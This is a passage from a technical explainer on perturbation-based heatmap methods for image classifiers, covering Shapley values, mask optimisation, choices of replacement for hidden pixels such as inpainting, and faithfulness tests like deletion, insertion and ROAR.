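where v(S) is the class score with only the regions in S visible and |S| is their number. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in S appear before i. Occlusion measures a single term of this sum, the one in which region i appears last and everything else is already visible, which is why it missed both dogs.

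Lundberg and Lee use a theorem from game theory to show that, among explanations that add up one value per region, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. First, the values and the score of the fully hidden photograph add up to the actual score (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.90). Second, a feature missing from the input gets a value of zero. Third, if the network changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible, that region's value does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first or the third.

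This is a strong result, but it holds only for a given way of hiding regions. Grey and blurred patches lead to different scores, and so to different Shapley values, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them. One number per region also can't show how regions interact. Suppose that, in another photograph, each dog independently adds 0.40 to the score. Each dog again gets 0.40, although hiding one now lowers the score to 0.50. The two maps are identical, so a user can't learn from either what would happen without the left dog.

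With 16 regions there are about 21 trillion orders, so software has to estimate the average. The direct way is to draw some orders at random, reveal the regions in each order, and average the contributions. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead collects randomly masked images and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but gives a mask with the visible set S the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

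where C(n, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| regions out of n. The formula gives infinite weight to the fully visible and fully hidden images, which forces the fit to match both exactly. If the software ran every mask, the fitted weights would be the Shapley values.

These weights differ sharply from LIME's. With 16 regions, a mask that hides or shows only one region has 3,432 times the weight of a mask that hides eight. LIME gives little weight to mostly grey photographs because they are far from the original, but KernelSHAP has to use them because the average over orders includes cases in which a region appears early, with almost nothing else visible.

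The regression usually gives more accurate estimates than sampling orders does with the same number of runs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares the two on a decision tree that uses ten features and on one that uses three out of 100, and the regression was much more accurate on both. Decision trees are far simpler than image networks, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

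### Letting an optimiser shape the mask

RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP all draw masks at random and then combine the scores. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, start with one mask and improve it step by step. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to hide as little of the photograph as possible while lowering the class score as far as possible. The mask m should minimise

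λ × (sum over all pixels of 1 − m) + f_c(x with mask m applied),

where f_c is the score of class c and λ is the price of hiding a pixel. At each step, a backward pass computes how the objective would change if each cell of the mask became slightly more visible, and the optimiser adjusts the cells accordingly. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps and a mask of 28 by 28 cells, which they enlarged to the size of the photograph. Because the method needs gradients, it is not a black-box method in the strict sense.

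An optimiser can give the mask shapes that a patch or a grid cannot, but with the formula above alone, it tends to produce fine patterns that change the network's output without hiding the object. Fong and Vedaldi therefore added a term that penalises abrupt changes in the mask, and randomly shifted the image by a few pixels between steps.

One of Fong and Vedaldi's maps was for a photograph that a network had labelled "chocolate sauce". The mask hid a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They then covered each by hand and found that the spoon did affect the score more. The training photographs they looked at for this class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but covering the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850. Any heatmap can be checked this way, and the check takes one forward pass.

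Fong and Vedaldi also used their masks to test the general hypothesis that faces matter more to a network than feet. They used 3,558 photographs from 76 classes of animals, and in every class the masks hid eyes more strongly than feet on average. The gap was large for tigers and very small for bison.

The weak point of the deletion game is its dependence on λ. A large λ gives a small mask that lowers the score a little, and a small λ gives a large mask that lowers it a lot. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that a mask's score, area and smoothness are not measured in the same units, so no balance between them has a clear meaning. They fix the area instead. For an area a, say 10% of the photograph, the optimiser searches for the smooth mask of that size that keeps the class score highest when everything outside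 it is blurred. To enforce the area, it sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a list of zeros followed by the right number of ones.

Repeating this for areas from 5% to 80% shows how much of the photograph the network needs. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% gave a higher raw score than keeping the whole photograph. Blurring a selected area of about 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. Fong and colleagues call the smallest mask that reaches a chosen score "extremal", and argue that finding it also shows that no smaller mask reaches that score. This is true only if the optimiser has found the best mask of each size, which gradient-based search cannot guarantee. The claim is still more precise than a heatmap's colours, because it gives the area as a percentage and someone can check it.

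### Regions that suffice and regions that destroy

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) distinguishes two regions that a heatmap might show. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In the photograph of two dogs, one dog is enough for the classifier to be confident, but both dogs must be removed to prevent that.

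In their example, a photograph of seals, the sufficient region was tiny and contained parts of one seal's face with its whiskers. A person would have struggled to recognise it, but the network still gave "seal" a probability of over 90%. The destroying region was much larger and covered all the seals. A user who saw only the sufficient region might conclude that the network had not detected the other seals.

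*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) seems to report the opposite. In its experiments, masks that delete evidence generally marked fewer pixels than masks that preserve it, because removing a few pixels was enough to destroy the evidence for a class. The two findings are compatible. If a photograph contains one object and the network needs several of its parts together, hiding one part can be enough to destroy the evidence. If the photograph contains several copies of the object, a mask has to hide them all. Comparing the sizes of the two regions is therefore a way to find out whether the evidence is easily destroyed or repeated across the image.

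Dabkowski and Gal look for one mask M that does both jobs. It should minimise

L(M) = λ_1 TV(M) + λ_2 AV(M) − log f_c(X, M) + λ_3 f_c(X, 1 − M)^λ_4,

where f_c(X, M) is the probability of class c when only the region marked by M is visible, and f_c(X, 1 − M) is the probability when that region is hidden and the rest is visible. The terms have the following effects:

- TV(M), the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, keeps the mask smooth.
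- AV(M), the average mask value, keeps the region small.
- The negative logarithm is close to zero if the region alone gives a probability near 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.
- The last term is small only if the network no longer recognises the class without the region.

The exponent λ_4, which they set to 0.3, increases the reward for lowering probabilities that are already low. With their λ_3 of 5, reducing the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the last term by 0.63. Without the exponent, the same reduction would lower the term by only 0.045, so the optimiser would do little to remove the remaining evidence.

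The formula favours marking both dogs. A mask over one dog leaves the other visible outside it, so the last term is 5 × 0.90^0.3 = 4.84. With a mask over both, it is 5 × 0.10^0.3 = 2.51. The third term is the same in both cases, so the larger mask wins unless its extra area and outline add more than 2.33 to the total. The result resembles a conventional picture of "the dogs", but no longer shows that one dog would have been enough. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce masks that score well on this formula, which is much faster than optimising a mask for each photograph.

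Recent work has returned to sufficient regions. SEAMS, by Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, looks for a small mask that keeps a chosen output of the network the same as for the full photograph. It minimises

(average squared difference between g(altered photograph) and g(original)) + λ × α,

where g is the output and α is a budget that limits how much of the photograph the mask can keep. The optimiser adjusts the budget along with the mask. Aiming for the same output is a real difference from maximising the score, since the porcupine mask pushed the score above its original value. The output can be a class probability or an internal summary of the image, and the masks for the two differ. SEAMS fills the hidden area with a mixture of a blurred and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph.

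To test the SEAMS masks, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and estimated the rest from their surroundings. The class probability averaged 74.2% on one vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them by attention) and 76.3% on another. The best competing method reached 56.4% and 58.9%. SEAMS optimises for what this test measures, so its lead over gradient-based maps is expected. But the extremal masks of Fong and colleagues also aim at sufficiency, and they reached only 23.7% and 26.2%. More optimisation did not always help. In a further comparison, the class probability fell from 79.6% after 50 steps to 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the drop to sparser masks from longer runs, which leave more of the top 10% unranked.

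Trędowicz and colleagues compared masks for the same photographs on a vision transformer and a convolutional network. The masks had a correlation of only about 0.3 between the two networks, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 between repeated runs on the same network. Random variation in the optimiser therefore explains little of the difference, and the two networks' answers probably depend on different parts of a photograph. They warn against reading a SEAMS mask as a map of importance, because the region is sufficient only in combination with the particular material that fills the rest of the image, and a second region might work equally well.

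One can also search for a sufficient region without gradients. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a photograph into 64 regions and looks for the best set of a fixed size. There are 4.4 billion ways to choose eight regions out of 64. Adding the best single region at each step avoids trying them all, but it can miss regions that are useful only together. The paper's method, TRACE, draws random sets of the right size, keeps those with the highest scores, and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. It returns the best set it has tried, which may not be the best possible.

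### Three choices behind every map

The methods look like separate inventions, but Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe them and many others, 26 in all, as versions of one scheme. Each method makes three choices: how to remove parts of the input, which output of the model to watch, and how to summarise the results. For maps of a single decision, the output is usually the score of one class, so the differences lie mainly in the other two choices:

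| Method | What replaces hidden regions | How the scores become a map |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Fixed colour | Fall in score when one region is hidden |
| RISE | Zeros | Average score when a region is visible |
| LIME | Fixed colour, such as grey | Weights of a linear model |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other examples in the data | Shapley values |
| Deletion mask (2017) | Usually blur | Small region whose removal lowers the score |
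| Fixed-area mask (2019) | Blur | Region of a given size that keeps the score highest |
| Sufficient and destroying mask (2017) | Blur, or random colour with noise | Division of the image into a region with the evidence and a rest without it |

For the second choice, some methods use an option not shown in the table and track the model's error against the correct label instead of the score. The resulting map marks the regions that support the correct label, even when the classifier predicts a different one. For the octopus that a network labelled "eel", it would show which regions pointed to "octopus" and which pointed away from it.

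The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues combined them to build more than 60 new methods. Exact results for RISE, LIME and Shapley values would take a run for every possible combination of regions, so the published versions are all approximations. The sliding patch is the only method in the table that needs just one run per region. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove a region, since the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones.

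The main practical benefit is working out why two maps of the same photograph disagree. A LIME map and a RISE map may differ because of the shapes of the hidden regions, what replaced them, or how the method combined the scores. The last of these is easy to check, because each superpixel's average score when visible can be calculated from the altered photographs LIME has already run, without another forward pass. If this RISE-style average ranks the superpixels as LIME did, the disagreement comes from the masks or the replacement, not from how the scores were combined.

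## What should replace the hidden pixels?

Perturbation methods hide part of a photograph by replacing the pixels there with other values, because a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. The network also responds to the replacement values, so the change in score reflects both the loss of the original content and the effect of the replacement.

Dabkowski and Gal write the altered image as

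E = X ⊙ M + A ⊙ (1 − M),

where X is the photograph, M is the mask and A is the replacement, an image of the same size that supplies the new pixels. Where the mask is 1 the photograph shows, and where it is 0 the replacement does. Values in between mix the two. A pixel with a brightness of 200, a mask value of 0.25 and a replacement of 120 becomes 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140. RISE, which only multiplies the photograph by the mask, is the case in which A is zero everywhere.

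Two programs that both replace hidden pixels with zeros may give the network different pictures, because zero does not always mean black. Many programs subtract the average colour of the training photographs before the image enters the network, and after that step zero stands for a medium grey.

### Plain colours, blur and noise

Any replacement can introduce new evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch, which the classifier may respond to as grass, raising the score of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". An occlusion map for "giraffe" would then show the covered region as evidence against the class, whatever the region contained.

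A colour can also fail because it resembles what it covers, as a black patch does on a black dog. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules for choosing the colour in LIME, including black, the mean colour of the superpixel, the mean colour of the image and the median colour along the superpixel's border. In a photograph that a network had labelled "band-aid", none of the eight made the band-aid the most important superpixel. Part of the problem is that superpixels follow the outlines of objects, so the network can still recognise an object from the shape of the flat patch covering it.

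In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2020), Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the gap in four ways and ran a classifier on the results to measure how much evidence remained. The classifier had recognised 92.3% of the original birds. It still gave the right species for 26.4% of the photographs when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was replaced with grey, 4.4% when it was replaced with random noise, and 8.9% when it was painted over by an inpainter, a network that fills gaps in photographs with plausible content. A lower figure is not necessarily better, because a strange patch may also confuse the classifier about evidence that is still visible. Some of the remaining correct answers may come from backgrounds typical of a species.

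Blur did worst because it removes fine detail but keeps colours and coarse shapes. Dabkowski and Gal mention seashores and mountains as scenes that are still recognisable when blurred. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole of each of 2,000 correctly classified photographs, the probability of the correct class still averaged 0.32. For one photograph it was 0.93, so blurring parts of that photograph could not be expected to show what the decision depended on. Noise removes more information, but it makes the image unlike an ordinary photograph.

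### When the network responds to the mask

In an extreme case, the pattern of the mask alone changes the classification. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently labelled "tabby cat", and a mask that stops the classifier from recognising the cat even though a person can hardly see the difference. Because the mask hides almost nothing, it is useless as a heatmap.

An optimiser finds such masks easily, as in the deletion game. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that this is because, on ImageNet, the score of a class falls whenever any of the 999 other classes gains. Raising the score of a particular class is harder, and they found fewer artefacts in masks optimised to keep the score high. Dabkowski and Gal penalised rough masks and also varied the replacement at random while training their mask-making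 network. They used a strong blur half of the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the network could not exploit the quirks of either.

Random masks can do similar damage without an optimiser. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. The scattered black squares somewhat resemble a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

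In a test on 10,000 photographs with half of each blacked out at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Filling the hidden pixels with the dataset's mean colour or random colours gave much the same result. Blurring them reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

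LIME depends on such images, so Jain and colleagues used it to map the same decisions with eight replacement colours. They then compared the most important regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed only slightly more than random maps did. A user who changes the colour from black to blue may therefore get a different explanation of the same decision. The problem is probably worse for LIME and RISE, which hide many regions at once, than for a single sliding patch, which leaves most of the photograph intact.

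### Averaging over likely contents

If no single replacement is neutral, one can try many and average the scores. Zintgraf and colleagues do this in prediction difference analysis, the method behind their maps of the cockatoo and the elephants. They estimate the probability of class c without region r as

p(c | x without r) = sum over possible contents v of p(v | rest of x) × p(c | x with v in r).

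Suppose a patch covers a dog's ear, and the network originally gave "dog" a probability of 0.90. The hidden area could contain fur (with a probability of 0.6), grass (0.3) or a wall (0.1), and the network gives "dog" 0.88, 0.60 and 0.50 with each of these in place. The weighted average is 0.528 + 0.180 + 0.050 = 0.758, a drop of about 0.14. The method then compares the log-odds of 0.90 and 0.758.

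It is hard to know which contents are likely. An earlier version of the method ignored the rest of the image. For photographs, this means filling the region with pieces from the same place in other photographs, which Zintgraf and colleagues call marginal sampling. They preferred conditional sampling, which takes the surroundings into account. To replace a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, they used a normal distribution to draw contents that fit the surrounding pixels within a 14 by 14 square. Ten samples per position were enough, but a map still took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

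Conditional sampling changes what the map measures. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a pixel now stands out only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. In their photograph of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high importance to pixels that were easy to predict from the surrounding ones, and conditional sampling did not. They consider this an improvement, but a network may well use an easily predicted stretch of plain brass, and the map will then understate its importance.

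*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) describes two further limits. Sampled contents can still introduce unexpected evidence, though they seldom mislead the network as badly as an optimised mask can. Averaging also doesn't help when evidence appears twice. In a photograph of two zebras, removing one zebra's head left the "zebra" probability at 0.9999 for AlexNet and 0.9995 for VGG16. Filling the gap with noise gave the same result, so this is the same problem as with the two dogs, which no choice of replacement solves.

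Gu and Tresp's own method avoids replacement pixels by cutting out one patch, enlarging it to the full input size and running the network on the patch alone. The network then receives a magnified detail without its context, so they recommend the method only for classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and position.

### Filling the gap with generated content

An inpainter can use far more of the photograph than a narrow frame around the hidden part. Chang and colleagues' method searches for a mask while a generator fills in the hidden part. They compared six kinds of filling on 1,971 photographs. The strongest generator gave the maps with the smallest share of their area outside the box around the object, which is a measure of localisation rather than faithfulness.

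Agarwal and Nguyen put an inpainter into the sliding patch, LIME and a mask optimiser. One of their photographs shows a freight car, which a network recognised with a probability of 0.832:

| What the method hides | Usual filling | Probability | Probability with inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the car (sliding patch) | Grey | 0.391 | 0.840 |
| Superpixels in the background (LIME) | Grey | 0.003 | 0.898 |
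| The car (mask optimiser) | Blur | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The second row is the best argument for inpainting. Grey superpixels around the car brought its score almost to zero, lower than a grey patch on the car itself did, even though the car was still there. The first row shows a drawback of inpainting. The inpainter filled in the hidden part of the car, so the score did not fall, and a map made from this run would give that part no importance.

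Generators can also fail by adding evidence that the score then reflects. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only a bird and had the inpainter fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the gaps with a text-to-image generator, steering it toward the classifier's second most probable class. It hides at most half of the image, because the generator often just adds another object when the gaps are larger.

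Lindl and colleagues tested a newer inpainting network, LaMa, in LIME. Their method, LILI, differs from LIME only in using LaMa to paint over the superpixels that LIME would fill with their mean colour. They chose LaMa because it is fairly small, with 27 million parameters. LIME typically needs 1,000 altered photographs for one map, and newer generators that paint more convincingly would take much longer than LaMa.

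LaMa was at first too good at its task. Superpixels often miss a thin rim of the object, and in a photograph of three rose hips, the leftover edges were enough for LaMa to paint the rose hips back. Lindl and colleagues therefore widened each hidden area by a few pixels, after which LaMa painted background instead. They then compared LILI with ordinary LIME and with LIME-G, Agarwal and Nguyen's version, which uses an older inpainter:

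| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Mean saliency metric (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.64 to −1.74 | −1.69 to −1.82 |
| Agreement between repeated maps (1 is complete) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per map | 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

The ranges show results for different widths of the extra margin. The distance in the first row is the difference between the features a classifier computes from real photographs and from altered ones. LILI's images were by far the closest to real ones, but the older inpainter did worse than a plain colour, so generated content is not always more natural by this measure.

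Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric tests whether a small part of the image is enough for the classifier. It crops the image to the smallest rectangle around the map's bright area, enlarges the crop, and runs the network on it. The score is log(a) − log(p), where a is the rectangle's share of the image (counted as at least 0.05) and p is the class probability. A rectangle that covers 20% of the image and gives a probability of 0.9 scores −1.50.

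LILI's best average score is 0.19 lower than LIME's, a small improvement given that the middle half of the scores for the 100 test photographs spans more than 1.0 with either method. The metric also favours compact maps, which puts classifiers that rely on a wide background at a disadvantage.

For the third row, Lindl and colleagues made ten maps of each photograph and compared how they ranked the top ten superpixels. LIME was the most stable. One likely reason is that LaMa fills a superpixel differently depending on which others are hidden, so the same superpixel gets different contents from run to run. LILI takes nearly three times as long as LIME on the same graphics processor.

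### Removing patches from the computation

With a vision transformer, software can leave a region out altogether. The network divides an image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the software can hide a region by deleting its tokens after this first step and passing on the rest with their positions unchanged. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens, so if 50 are deleted, the later layers process the remaining 146.

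Jain and colleagues compared deleting tokens with blacking out pixels. With tokens deleted, the transformer kept its original prediction for the flatworm in two of three cases and predicted "sea slug", a similar animal, in the other. Its predictions were not concentrated in a few classes, even with half the patches removed. Blacking out pixels disrupted the transformer less than it disrupted ResNet-50, but deleting tokens disrupted the transformer even less.

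Deletion involves no fill colour, so the LIME maps could not vary with the choice of colour. This consistency does not prove that the maps are correct. Deletion also removes whole patches, even when a superpixel covers only part of one. And because each patch is either kept or removed, an optimiser that adjusts a mask gradually cannot use deletion directly.

Convolutional networks have to be trained to handle gaps instead. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out, and most of the bias disappeared. The same retraining barely changed the transformer, which suggests that it already handled missing tokens fairly well. But a map of the retrained network's decisions may not apply to the original network already in use.

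Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, avoid this objection by building the mask into the classifier from the start. They train it on both full and masked images, filling the hidden area with noise that has the same average and spread of pixel values as the photograph. The network in use is therefore the same one that was trained on masked images. This approach does not help explain an existing classifier.

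Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a cheaper repair. They show that vision transformers also suffer if the software blacks out pixels. In one brain scan, a transformer correctly detected a tumour, but switched to "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Their method, MCal, leaves the network alone and corrects its raw scores z with a linear formula,

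R(z) = Wz + b,

choosing W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the full one. The bias grows with the hidden share of the image, so they recommend a separate correction for each share. On medical data, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, and LIME and SHAP maps of brain scans improved on a test of whether the marked regions alone sustain the prediction.

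The success of such a simple correction suggests that much of the bias is a regular shift towards certain classes. With 1,000 classes, MCal is likely to overfit unless the user simplifies W, because W and b contain about a million numbers. The training target also remains "tumour" when the black squares cover the tumour, so the correction might offset some genuine loss of evidence. The map then describes the network together with its correction.

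### Odd images or the wrong question?

Chang and colleagues object to grey patches and blur because these produce images unlike any the classifier was trained on. The fall in score may then be an artefact, as the freight car and the crossword puzzles suggest. If so, the map shows how the classifier responds to unfamiliar images, which is not what users need explained.

The opposing argument is that realistic filling changes what the heatmap explains. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes this trade-off for features in general. Ignoring the links between features forces a model to deal with unrealistic combinations, while respecting those links changes what the explanation is about. For example, the score of the polar bear classifier from the beginning fell from 84% to 30% when the snow was covered. An inpainter trained on many photographs of polar bears would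 probably fill the gap with snow, since snow usually surrounds a bear. The score would then stay near 84%, and the map would miss the classifier's reliance on snow, which is the shortcut the developer was looking for.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the opposite error in tables of health data. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. Shapley values that accounted for correlations between features still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features the model did use. An inpainter could similarly make a region that the classifier ignores seem important, if changing that region changes what the inpainter paints elsewhere.

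Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. Breaking the links between features worked better for explaining to applicants why a bank's model refused them a loan, because changing the features that ranked highest lowered the predicted risk much faster. Keeping the links recovered more of the genes, out of 1,000, that determine a simulated response to a drug. A heatmap is meant to explain a classifier, which resembles the loan case. But Chen and colleagues used linear models, which apply the same formula to unusual inputs as to ordinary ones. Image networks can behave erratically on unusual inputs, so the loan result does not remove the objection to odd images.

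For a developer hunting for shortcuts, the risk that a generator restores the evidence is the more serious one. The general formula allows any image as the replacement, so the developer can fill the area around the bear with grass and test the suspicion directly. For someone who wants to know what a region adds to the rest of the photograph, realistic filling is the better choice. Each replacement gives the map a different meaning:

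| Replacement | What the fall in score measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | The effect of turning the region into a flat patch of that colour | The colour or outline suggests a class |
| Blur | The effect of losing fine detail | Coarse shapes and colours still identify the scene |
| Noise | The effect of turning the region into random texture | The network reacts to the texture |
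| Pieces of other photographs | The average effect of unrelated content | The pieces do not fit their surroundings |
| Likely or generated content | What the region adds to what the rest suggests | The filling restores the evidence or adds new evidence |
| Deleted tokens | The effect of computing the answer from the other patches alone | The outline of the gap may still reveal a shape |

The replacement also affects tests of heatmaps, because those tests remove parts of the image too (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*).

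When two replacements give different maps, the altered photographs often show why. Part of the freight car, for example, appears important when it is covered with grey but not when it is inpainted. The inpainted picture still shows a complete car, so its score of 0.840 doesn't measure how well the network recognizes the car without that part. With grey, the score falls to 0.391, but the patch itself may cause some of that fall. Covering an equally large piece of background with the same grey gives a rough estimate of how much, and takes one more forward pass.

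## How is a map's faithfulness tested?

There is no known correct heatmap for a natural photograph to test a map against. A person can outline a dog in the photograph, but the classifier's score may have depended on other pixels. The network's computation determines which pixels mattered, and people can't interpret that computation directly.

Researchers test a map's faithfulness indirectly, by checking predictions it implies about the network. For example, if a map is faithful, hiding its brightest region should lower the network's score more than hiding another region of the same size. Different tests check different predictions, so a map can do well on one and badly on another.

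### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues published two tests together with RISE. The deletion test removes pixels in the order of their importance on the map:

1. Run the network on the untouched photograph and record the class score.
2. Rank all pixels from most to least important according to the map.
3. Set the next batch of pixels in the ranking to zero, run the network again and record the new score.
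4. Repeat step 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the score against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the pixels well, the score collapses early and the area is small. For scores h_0, h_1, …, h_n recorded at equal steps, the area is approximately

AUC = (1 / n) × (h_0 / 2 + h_1 + … + h_(n−1) + h_n / 2).

Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 0.90, and the software removes a quarter of the pixels at a time, starting with those the map marks as most important. With one map, the scores are 0.90, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, so the area under the curve is 0.20. With another, they are 0.90, 0.80, 0.50, 0.10 and 0, and the area is 0.46. The first map is better by this measure because the first quarter of the pixels removed contained most of what the score depended on.

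The insertion test instead starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels, most important first. If the map is faithful, the score should rise early, so a larger area under the score curve is better.

The insertion test starts from a blurred photograph because revealing pixels on a plain background can create sharp outlines, and the network might classify an oval piece as a balloon. For the deletion test, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to zero, since the aim is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Blurring a small region has little effect, because a good classifier can make up for the missing detail from the surroundings. The aim is also a weakness, because a map can get a good deletion score by ranking first the pixels whose removal disrupts the classification, whether or not the network relied on them in the original photograph.

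In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues reported these averages for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Forward passes per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 8,000 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 1,000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 1, plus a backward pass |
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 | 441 |

At the time, this was good evidence that a black-box method could match one with access to the network's internals. But RISE used by far the most forward passes, so the table doesn't show how the methods compare with equal compute. The scores also aren't comparable between networks. RISE had a deletion score of 0.098 for VGG16, lower than for ResNet50, although VGG16 is the weaker classifier. A network that assigns lower probabilities to its answers starts with a lower curve, which reduces the area under it regardless of the map.

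### When the test hides pixels the way the map did

RISE and the deletion test both set pixels to zero and measure the score. If black regions push a network towards "crossword puzzle", as they did with ResNet-50 in the previous section, they lower the dog score both when RISE makes the map and when the test checks it. The map then scores better because it reflects how black regions affect the network. Grad-CAM doesn't hide pixels, so its maps cannot benefit in this way. In general, a test that hides pixels favours methods that hide them in the same way.

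Because of this circularity, a small lead on the deletion test is weak evidence of faithfulness. But the circularity doesn't explain every result in the table. RISE also came first on the insertion test, which uses blur, and the sliding patch came last on both tests even though it hides pixels too.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, similarly conclude that tests of faithfulness share the problems of the perturbation methods on aerial and satellite images. In one of their images, a network gave "agricultural land" a score of 0.90. The score rose to 0.99 when a black rectangle covered part of the fields, and it was still 0.38 when most of the image was black. Fields fill so much of the picture that no small region is essential, so a deletion curve for this image could rise at first even if the map were faithful.

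The choice of replacement can also hide real differences between maps. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran the deletion test on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three groups: no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed 5% of the patches at a time, using four kinds of removal, and compared the maps with a random order. One kind, attention masking, leaves the pixels alone and stops the transformer from using the selected patches, much like the deletion of tokens in the previous section. The deletion scores for maps of a specific class were:

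| Removal | Random order | Best map | Worst map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black replacement, every method scored close to random, but with attention masking, the same maps of the same network were clearly better than a random order. Someone who had run only the black version might have concluded that none of the maps was faithful. The "black" value lay far outside the range of any real scan, and Poolpol and colleagues think such unfamiliar input probably caused the poor separation. A random order scored 0.355, close to the average probability of a third that a network with no useful information gives the right class when there are three. A few black patches therefore seem to have destroyed the prediction wherever they were,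 which left a good map little room to do better.

The order of the two best methods also changed with the replacement. A variant of attention rollout that uses gradients narrowly beat Grad-CAM with black patches, Grad-CAM was ahead with white ones, and the two tied when the test used attention masking. These differences are small, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. The study did not include perturbation methods, so it can't show how much an occlusion map made with black patches would gain from a test that also used them.

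It does show that deletion can detect whether a map is specific to a class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. All the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant example, so a radiologist who looked only at that example would have had little reason to prefer one to another, but their average scores differed widely.

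Some researchers instead remove the least important pixels first, so the classifier should keep its accuracy for as long as possible. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, describe removing the most important pixels but treat high remaining accuracy as success, which makes sense only if the least important pixels go first. Assuming that order, RISE and occlusion did best when up to 20% of the pixels were gone. Removing pixels in the order given by either method could even raise accuracy at first, possibly because both methods also identify regions that count against a class. Once more than 60% of the pixels were gone, Grad-CAM did better than occlusion, so how methods rank can depend on how much of the image the test removes.

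### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the loss of information from the network's reaction to strange images. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), trains new networks for which the altered images are normal:

1. Train a network and make a map for every training and test image.
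2. In each image, replace the most important pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other shares of the pixels, from 10% to 90%.

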